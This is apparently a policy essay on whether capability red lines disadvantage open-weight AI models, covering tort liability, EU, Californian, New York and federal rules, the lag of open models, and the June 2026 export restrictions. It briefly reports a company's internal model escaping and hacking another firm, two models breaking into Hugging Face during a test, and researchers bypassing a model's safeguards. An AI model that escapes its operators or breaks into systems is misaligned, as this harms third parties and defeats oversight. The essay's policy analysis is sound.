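A model can also become more capable after its developer has finished with it. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, researchers had released about a thousand worked examples that anyone could use to train such a model to reason at length before answering. Nobody could do this so cheaply when Meta published the model. Casper and colleagues call this hidden potential a "capability overhang" and say researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models.

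Closed models have overhangs too, but their developers can retest them and add protection. For open models, both ways of applying the rule are unsatisfactory. If the limit applies continuously, a developer could comply on release day and break the rule two years later because of someone else's discovery, with no way to comply again. If it applies only at release, some published models will later cross the line legally.

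An old model can also become less dangerous over time, because defenders fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Tse and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack, and note that open models can help defenders prepare.

### Who answers for a derivative model?

Even without a red line, people harmed by a model can sue under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. A red line in national law would strengthen their case, because courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

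Suppose one person downloads a model, a second removes its safeguards and republishes it, and a third uses the new version in an attack. Open-model licences are meant to settle in advance who is responsible. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reproduces one that makes the user "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the model. That licence also disclaims the contributors' liability "to You", meaning the person who accepted it. The victim never accepted it, so the disclaimer gives the developer little protection against the victim's claim.

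American law has not settled that claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model for medical diagnosis and harms a patient. He thinks the original developer should not be liable unless it had reason to distrust the university. He finds deliberate misuse harder. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for it, but he leaves the limits open. In the older cases he cites, car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences, but a Florida court held that someone who possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A published model's capabilities would largely determine whether a judge saw it as more like a car or more like anthrax.

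Lawmakers can decide who is responsible for altered versions of a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a "covered model *or covered model derivative*" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, in the text that Lawfare quotes. This would have put at least part of the responsibility for altered versions on the original developer. EU rules put more of it on those who alter or deploy them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), anyone who significantly modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, and those who deploy modified models bear product liability. This protects the original developer best when the modifier is a known company with money. If an anonymous user uploaded the altered version, the original developer may be the only defendant worth suing.

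### Reasonable care without custody

Negligence law asks whether a defendant took reasonable care. A closed lab can point to its monitoring and its response to incidents. An open developer has to take nearly all its precautions before publication. It can keep hazardous material out of the training data, test the model with its refusals removed, and release it in stages. If the results are still bad, the only precaution left is to withhold the weights.

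Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that generosity does not excuse carelessness. Courts once excused charities on similar grounds but have since abandoned the idea. A duty of care need not be measured by what closed labs do, though the AI Frontiers commentator feared it would be. If the industry's custom is to monitor users, every open developer departs from it by publishing its model, however thoroughly it tested. The AI policy group Fathom warns that jurors may also have to judge a release years afterward, when the field has changed.

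Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence to strict liability, which would hold a developer liable for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Negligence lets a court weigh the benefits of a release as well as its risks. Weighing benefits matters especially for open models, because much of their benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing, such as independent safety researchers. Ramakrishnan also warns that any liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, since the results could be used against them. An open developer's most useful test, which examines the model without refusals, also produces the most incriminating results.

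### Why an unknown bill deters more than a known cost

A developer can budget for a known cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model carries either a fixed fee of $20 million or a 2% chance of a $1 billion judgment. Both have the same expected cost, but the judgment could bankrupt a company that could easily afford the fee.

Uncertainty can make even a company that cares only about averages too cautious. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled a firm that doesn't know where a court will draw the line. Let *x* be how much risk the firm takes, *B*(*x*) its benefit, *L*(*x*) the expected harm to others and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court finds *x* excessive. If a liable firm pays for all the harm, it expects to gain *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). Let *x*\* be the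 level that is best for society, where a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit. At that point, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is:

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*) × *L*(*x*\*)

The first term is positive because the firm may escape liability, which tempts it to take too much risk. The second is negative because additional risk raises the chance that the firm pays full damages. When the damages are very large and that chance rises steeply with risk, the second term outweighs the first, and the firm takes less risk than would be best for society. Publishing a model that might help cause a catastrophe plausibly meets both conditions.

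Uncertainty about liability does not make every developer too cautious. Calfee and Craswell found that it can also lead firms to take too much risk, and a start-up with few assets, or a lab beyond the reach of the victims' courts, may hardly worry about a billion-dollar judgment. Uncertain liability should therefore most deter large, solvent companies, which are also the most able to publish a frontier model.

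Insurance normally turns an unknown bill into a known premium, but insurers are pulling back from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as effectively prohibited. Closed labs also have trouble getting insured, and OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million. But CSIS thinks insurers' most basic problem is that they can't see how their clients use AI. A closed lab could show them records of how customers use its model, while an open developer has no such records.

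A precise red line could reduce this uncertainty. If the law protected any developer whose model scored below 10% on a defined test, developers would know whether they complied, even if the limit was strict. They would be less sure under a duty to provide "adequate safeguards".

### Whether an unequal burden is unfair

Supporters of capability rules can accept all of this and still defend the rule. In the invented example, publishing the weights gives everyone a permanent tool that helps with most forbidden requests, while the closed service almost never helps with them. A limit on what the public can obtain should treat the two differently. A bridge's weight limit stops lorries but not bicycles, and that does not make it unfair to lorry drivers. This view is not confined to closed labs, since Z.ai, an open-weight developer, co-wrote the framework that recommends a lower threshold for open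 models.

This is a good answer to a complaint about fairness between developers, but it assumes that a higher test score means more real-world harm. It also doesn't address the objectors' larger worry about who ends up controlling AI. And it works better for some red lines than for others. Tse and colleagues apply their stricter standard to misuse and accidents but not to loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. A model that can escape its operators may be dangerous on any computer, including its developer's. According to Ramakrishnan, one company's internal model has already escaped and hacked into another firm, and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

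Objectors also reply that the closed service's 1% is too low. Ramakrishnan calls closed labs' protections "decidedly imperfect" and cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the best-protected ones now take longer to break. Some closed labs let customers pay to retrain their models, which can also weaken the refusals. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used Claude, its closed model, to try to break into American government systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Insiders or foreign governments could also steal a closed model's weights and would then have the 60% version.

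In the example, if a share *s* of forbidden requests comes from people who have got past the safeguards, the closed service helps with 1% × (1 − *s*) + 60% × *s* of those requests. This rate exceeds the 10% limit once *s* passes about 15%. A standard test could easily miss the excess, because the people most determined to cause harm are also the most likely to get past the safeguards.

Still, a failure in a closed service is usually easier to contain. Anthropic, for example, could detect the hackers because they were using its service. Theft of the weights is the exception, because a thief keeps them as permanently as anyone who downloads an open model, though at first only the thief has them.

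The rejoinder is strongest against how a regulator might run the test. Tse and colleagues would judge an open model by the worst that outsiders could do with it, but would let a closed one be judged "as the provider intends it to run". A regulator who followed this literally would give closed labs credit for safeguards that nobody had tried to break. Some of the extra burden on open developers would then come from the test rather than from any difference in danger. To avoid that, the regulator would also have to try to break the closed service's safeguards and check how well the company protects its weights from theft.

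## What have laws with capability or compute thresholds done to open release?

The objection's third step is a prediction that open-weight developers will run into legal trouble at a lower level of capability than closed labs. The European Union, California and New York have all written rules for the most advanced models, so there is some evidence to check this against. The evidence is weakest on outright prohibitions, because the rules now in force mostly require developers to test, document and report. The California and New York legislatures each passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but neither ban took effect, so nobody knows how open-weight developers would behave under one.

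Hardly any of these laws measure capability directly. Most set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, when there is no model to test. But a compute threshold misses capable models trained with relatively little compute. By outside estimates, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled leading closed models when it came out in December 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

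| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Same duties as closed models |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Be able to shut the model down; no release at unreasonable risk | Developer responsible for most altered copies |
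| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus faster incident reports and ownership disclosure | No general exemption |

### Where the European exemption ends

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the lower tier usually starts at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters. Developers in this tier must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Unless their models are open-source, they must also write documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, and appoint an EU representative if they are based outside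 the EU.

To qualify for this exemption, a model's licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer may not make money from it. According to *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, a licence fails if it allows only research use or requires a separate agreement from companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence requires such an agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so even a small Llama model appears to fall outside the exemption.

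No part of the exemption applies to the upper tier, models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this tier, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

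Those duties are worded the same for open and closed models, but open developers cannot monitor copies of their models, so they will find it harder to track incidents and reduce risks from the models' use. The duty to protect a model against theft, however, hardly matters once anyone can download it.

The Act doesn't forbid anyone to publish an upper-tier model, but enforcement could block publication in a particular case. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. This does put smaller firms at a disadvantage,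 as objectors fear, but the cause is their size, and a small closed lab has the same exposure.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. A company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that it complies in some other way.

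Of the two best-known Western publishers of open weights, Mistral signed the EU's AI Code of Practice and Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which mostly sells closed models, signed only the safety chapter. Mistral's decision suggests that some publishers of open weights can accept the Code, though signing required little of Mistral if its strongest models were near or below the threshold. Meta's refusal may partly reflect its years of fighting European regulators over other laws. Neither company's choice is strong evidence of how it would respond to a ban.

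### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies with upper-tier models got extra questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies.

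Since then, public pressure has been on closed labs. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners were still urging the Commission to move on from questions to evaluations, market removal and fines. The campaigners also complained that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

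The EU rules took effect in August 2025, but regulators have been able to enforce them for only four months. An open developer that ignored them during the first year took little immediate risk, so its conduct that year is weak evidence of how the law will affect it later.

Parliament also amended the Act in June 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, which mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delays do not apply to the duties on general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only gave the EU more time.

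One addition in the Omnibus is closer to a capability prohibition than anything else now in force. The AI Act already banned eight practices, such as social scoring. Since 2 December it has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "nudification" apps as an example. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a general image model that refuses such requests until someone retrains it. That depends on whether "systems that generate" means systems that do so as supplied or systems that could be made to. The wider reading would hurt publishers of open image models most. The ban has been in force for only days, so its effects are unknown.

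### Who is responsible for an altered model?

In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only its own changes and any new training data. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person most likely to make a published model dangerous takes on none of the AI Act's duties for model providers. The original developer still has to assess the risks of its model's use, plausibly including the risk that people will remove its safeguards.

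California's SB 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, including its copies and derivatives. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Amendments later that year limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it no longer applied to copies that other people had downloaded.

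Under the early bill, the original developer also stayed responsible for a model no matter how much others changed it. In the final version, responsibility passed to anyone who fine-tuned the model using at least 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. That compute is 30% of the bill's 10^26 threshold, almost the same proportion as in Europe. The consequences would have been heavier than in Europe because SB 1047 would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm, and the original developer would have remained responsible after ordinary fine-tuning. Objectors to SB 1047 were right about the shutdown duty in the first draft. Legislators fixed that but not the original developer's exposure for derivatives, which Lambert had considered the bigger deterrent.

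Lawmakers have since mostly stopped addressing who is responsible for modified models. SB 53, the Californian law that succeeded SB 1047, defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A person who downloads a frontier model and retrains it slightly doesn't seem to qualify, and the law doesn't explicitly make the original developer responsible for derivatives.

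When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her memo listed agreed changes to the law. One would let a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified explain the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is a modest concession to open developers, who cannot investigate incidents on other people's computers.

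### Two bans that never took effect

The final SB 1047 contained a capability prohibition that would have barred developers from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not give the bill's effect on open models as a reason.

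New York went a step further and enacted a ban. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version of 27 March 2026 removes the ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version also removes the requirement for annual independent audits and lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Cooley, a law firm, describes most of the changes as aligning New York with California.

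The amended law also dropped a rule on distilled models, a less conspicuous change that may have mattered as much to open developers. The original law counted a model as "frontier" if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, even if its own training took far less than 10^26 FLOP. Many cheap open-weight models might have met that definition, especially after the accusations of distillation in July 2026. The amended law uses only the compute threshold.

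"Unreasonable risk" is also the sort of vague standard that, in Calfee and Craswell's model, can make a solvent firm too cautious. Two governors rejected these bans before anyone could observe their effects, so their removal doesn't prove that they were harmful.

A duty to disclose remains in both states. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and how it takes safeguards into account before deployment. If a company's framework promises never to publish the weights of a model above some threshold, the company is legally bound by that promise. The framework binds developers only to what they promise in it, which gives them some reason to write vague promises. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the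 annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework.

SB 53's drafters clearly expected some developers to publish weights. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify and copy, and its cybersecurity provision covers only "unreleased" weights. Before deployment, a developer has to publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, but the model card that usually accompanies a release can serve as that report. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't need a framework.

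SB 53 makes a narrower exception for dangers that already exist. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous help from its model by pointing to a rival's downloadable model that offers the same help.

### What Washington has proposed

Federal lawmakers returned to stronger measures in 2026 with the FRONTIER Act, which would set the same 10^26 threshold and replace state rules on catastrophic risk with national ones. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* released by Representative Lori Trahan's office in July 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only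 with a new finding. If the developer challenged the order, the government would have to justify it.

These orders could cover models that a closed lab uses only internally, which rules that apply at release do not. But a closed lab could add safeguards and have the order lifted, while an open developer might never be able to meet a condition that depended on monitoring.

Two features of the bill would soften this. Its definition of weapons-related risk counts only assistance "not otherwise publicly available", so a model that adds little to what people can already download might fall outside it. Its strictest rules, which require an independent body to check whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That excludes start-ups such as Mistral.

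A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could appeal to a federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these details from Reuters, whose sources were Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with such models. An open-weight developer might therefore be exempt today but covered after one strong release. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

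In the same month, Congress also moved in the opposite direction, advancing legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

The White House's voluntary review of closed models comes closer to an actual capability threshold. Ramkumar (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the review covers American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, as measured by benchmarks. Open-weight models are exempt, which gives their developers an advantage, at least for now. Testing is voluntary in name, but executives told the newspaper that skipping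 it would be risky.

### What developers withheld, and why

Meta is the best-known example of a company withholding open models from the EU. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The Llama 3.2 licence that September excluded people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions, and the Llama 4 licence repeated the exclusion in 2025.

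It is hard to attribute Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its multimodal Llama 3.2 models to the AI Act's compute threshold. Meta's dispute at the time was over privacy law, particularly whether it could train on European users' data. In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, without excluding Europeans. By Meta's own figures, training it took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the Act's threshold, while the multimodal Llama 3.2 models were much smaller. A company that feared the threshold would have restricted the larger model and released the smaller ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Act's duties for such models began only in August 2025 and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

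Companies have also held back closed products from Europe. In June 2024, Apple delayed several AI features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These cases show that European regulation can keep AI products out of the market, but not that rules on dangerous capability do so or that open release suffers more.

Developers have also kept releasing open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-OSS on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties began to apply. Later that month xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, a year-old model whose training took roughly 3×10^25 FLOP by outside estimates. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. These releases are evidence against a strong version of the third step, that any legal threshold deters developers from open release.

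Open releases have continued under these laws, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that the laws don't deter them. Few developers disclose how much computing power they used, so it is often unclear whether a new open model crossed a threshold. Many of the strongest releases came from Chinese companies, which may not expect European or Californian regulators to pursue them. Grok 2.5 was on the market before the EU's duties began, so xAI may have more time to comply. Nobody can count the models that developers quietly decided not to publish.

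A developer that withholds a model usually has more than one reason. Meta delayed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, before the EU's upper-tier duties applied, and press reports blamed disappointing performance. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may also keep it private to sell access. None of the cases above can be confidently attributed to a capability rule, because in none of them did a developer publish a model where the rule didn't apply and withhold the same model where it did, for a reason that privacy law, competition law and price don't explain.

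The 2023 estimate of compliance costs, about 1% of development costs, doesn't show how these laws have affected open release either. It predates the Code of Practice and leaves out liability for misuse by third parties. The state laws create little of that liability because they mostly require disclosure.

The clearest recent delays affected closed models. OpenAI held back its latest tools in 2026 while the administration finished its review framework, and two versions of Anthropic's Mythos were temporarily shut down, according to Ramkumar. American open-weight developers did not have to wait for such a review.

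## Would prohibitions leave frontier AI to a few closed firms?

A few closed firms already have the most capable models, and they got there without a capability prohibition. The fourth step of the objection is that a red line would make their lead of some months permanent. Whether it would depends on the size and cause of the lead, and on whether the rule would stop closed labs too. The US government restricted the strongest closed models in June 2026, which is some evidence on the last point.

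### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far downloadable models lag, it took the best one on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted a downloadable model as having caught up with an older closed one if the downloadable model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

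That fairly generous test gives an average lag of four months, or six if the open model's main score has to be higher. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

Hacking ability matters more to a red line than general ability does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short security tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking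 than the strongest closed American models. The later entries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-weight lag at six to seven months.

| What the testers measured | When | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
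| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking series use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

Epoch AI thinks its general figure for how far open models lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models. The measured gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws.

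### What a red line would do to the gap

Closed labs reach any fixed level of capability first, so a red line would stop them first unless it let them cross with safeguards.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, a rise of about a point a month. If a rule stopped all developers at the level closed models had just reached, open developers would catch up some months later and the gap would disappear, at least among models the public can use. If closed labs could instead continue as long as they had adequate safeguards, open developers would still reach that level but would have to stop there while closed models kept improving. A year later the gap would be about 20 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, instead of 8.

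The 20 points are probably an overestimate, because a red line covers only particular dangers. An open developer could leave hazardous biology out of the training data and still improve its model at translation or accounting. Hacking is harder to leave out because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Anthropic has found it hard to separate the two even with filters, which also block some harmless coding requests.

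### Why open models trail without a ban

A lack of money and chips already holds open developers back. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, though it marks the figure as speculative. Moonshot used less than a tenth as much for Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest downloadable models of early 2026. That amount is also below the compute thresholds in the European, Californian and New York laws, so those thresholds can't explain why Kimi K2.5 trailed.

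Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Matching an existing model costs much less than building the first one at that level, because a later developer can use better methods and sometimes the outputs of stronger models. So a tight budget may keep an open developer a few months behind but still able to compete.

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reports that Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research blames the controls for keeping those companies off the cutting edge. DeepSeek, which publishes its models, estimated this spring that it was three to six months behind.

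Some developers that can build stronger models choose to sell access to them instead of publishing the weights. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Google publishes its small Gemma models but keeps Gemini's weights private.

### What Meta and OpenAI chose to publish

Meta is the most important case because its strategy was once to publish its best models. It released the Llama series this way, including a 405-billion-parameter model in July 2024. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. By then Meta had set up a new division, Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to help lead it.

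Meta's Superintelligence Lab released its first public model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, which had met a middling reception. Zuckerberg said that some later Muse models would be open.

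On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark. It also promised to publish the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In an essay, Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had sought government help against large-scale distillation. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta also had a commercial motive, since its recent models had fallen short of its rivals' and it needed to reassure investors.

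Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April although no law prohibited an open release, and it returned to open releases in August despite the threat of stricter rules. Zuckerberg cited safety as a reason for caution, but Meta's competitive position explains the timing better.

Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark also affected the gap between the best open and closed models. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index. The leading closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored just under 158, and GLM-5.1, a leading downloadable model, scored 150. Publishing Muse Spark would have cut the gap by about two-thirds. These scores have wide margins of error, but the comparison suggests that one company's commercial decision can affect the best open models as much as a regulation can.

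OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b after years of keeping its main models private. But the model was well behind OpenAI's best, scoring 141 on the index against 150 for GPT-5. Less than two weeks earlier, Alibaba had published a model that scored 146. On this measure OpenAI's release did not advance the open frontier, although it gave users a capable American alternative. Companies that sell access to their best model have an obvious reason to publish only weaker ones, and they would still have it if governments abandoned red lines.

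### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

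The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, a result in which it had an obvious interest. These models included Kimi K2.7, the successor to a model that Moonshot had published for anyone to download. If Anthropic is right, the order took a model with safeguards off the market because of an ability that models without them already had.

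The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statutory power to put interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this legal basis novel and uncertain. Export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer and never sees the weights or code. A 23 June lawsuit made a similar argument. The department's undersecretary for export controls said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He added that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

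Handing over a model's weights probably does count as releasing technology, so the government might have a stronger case for stopping an American open-weight developer before it published. After publication, the developer could invoke an exception for software already in wide circulation.

The administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to customers the government had cleared, and OpenAI did so on 26 June, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The same day, the government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July after government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official denied that companies needed one,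 citing a 2 June executive order that bars mandatory licensing of AI models.

The Anthropic order applied by nationality and OpenAI's limits were nominally voluntary, so neither was formally a capability prohibition. But officials acted because of what the models could do, which makes the June measures the closest thing so far to a test of a red line. Closed models faced restrictions first. They were the most capable, and their owners could obey an order within hours.

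They also returned to the market in the way objectors expect. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and government testers examined it. An open-weight developer could not have used that remedy, because its users can turn filters off.

A stricter standard would have had a different result. Anthropic protested in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier lab. Closed labs would then lose their market advantage, though they could still use their models internally.

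### Did buyers move to open models?

Some customers switched to open-weight models, but the shift had begun earlier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just as Anthropic's models became unavailable, and its shares rose more than 30% the following Monday. Z.ai told customers that frontier intelligence should not be subject to withdrawal "by a handful of rules". On OpenRouter, which developers use to send requests to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to AFP's report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*.

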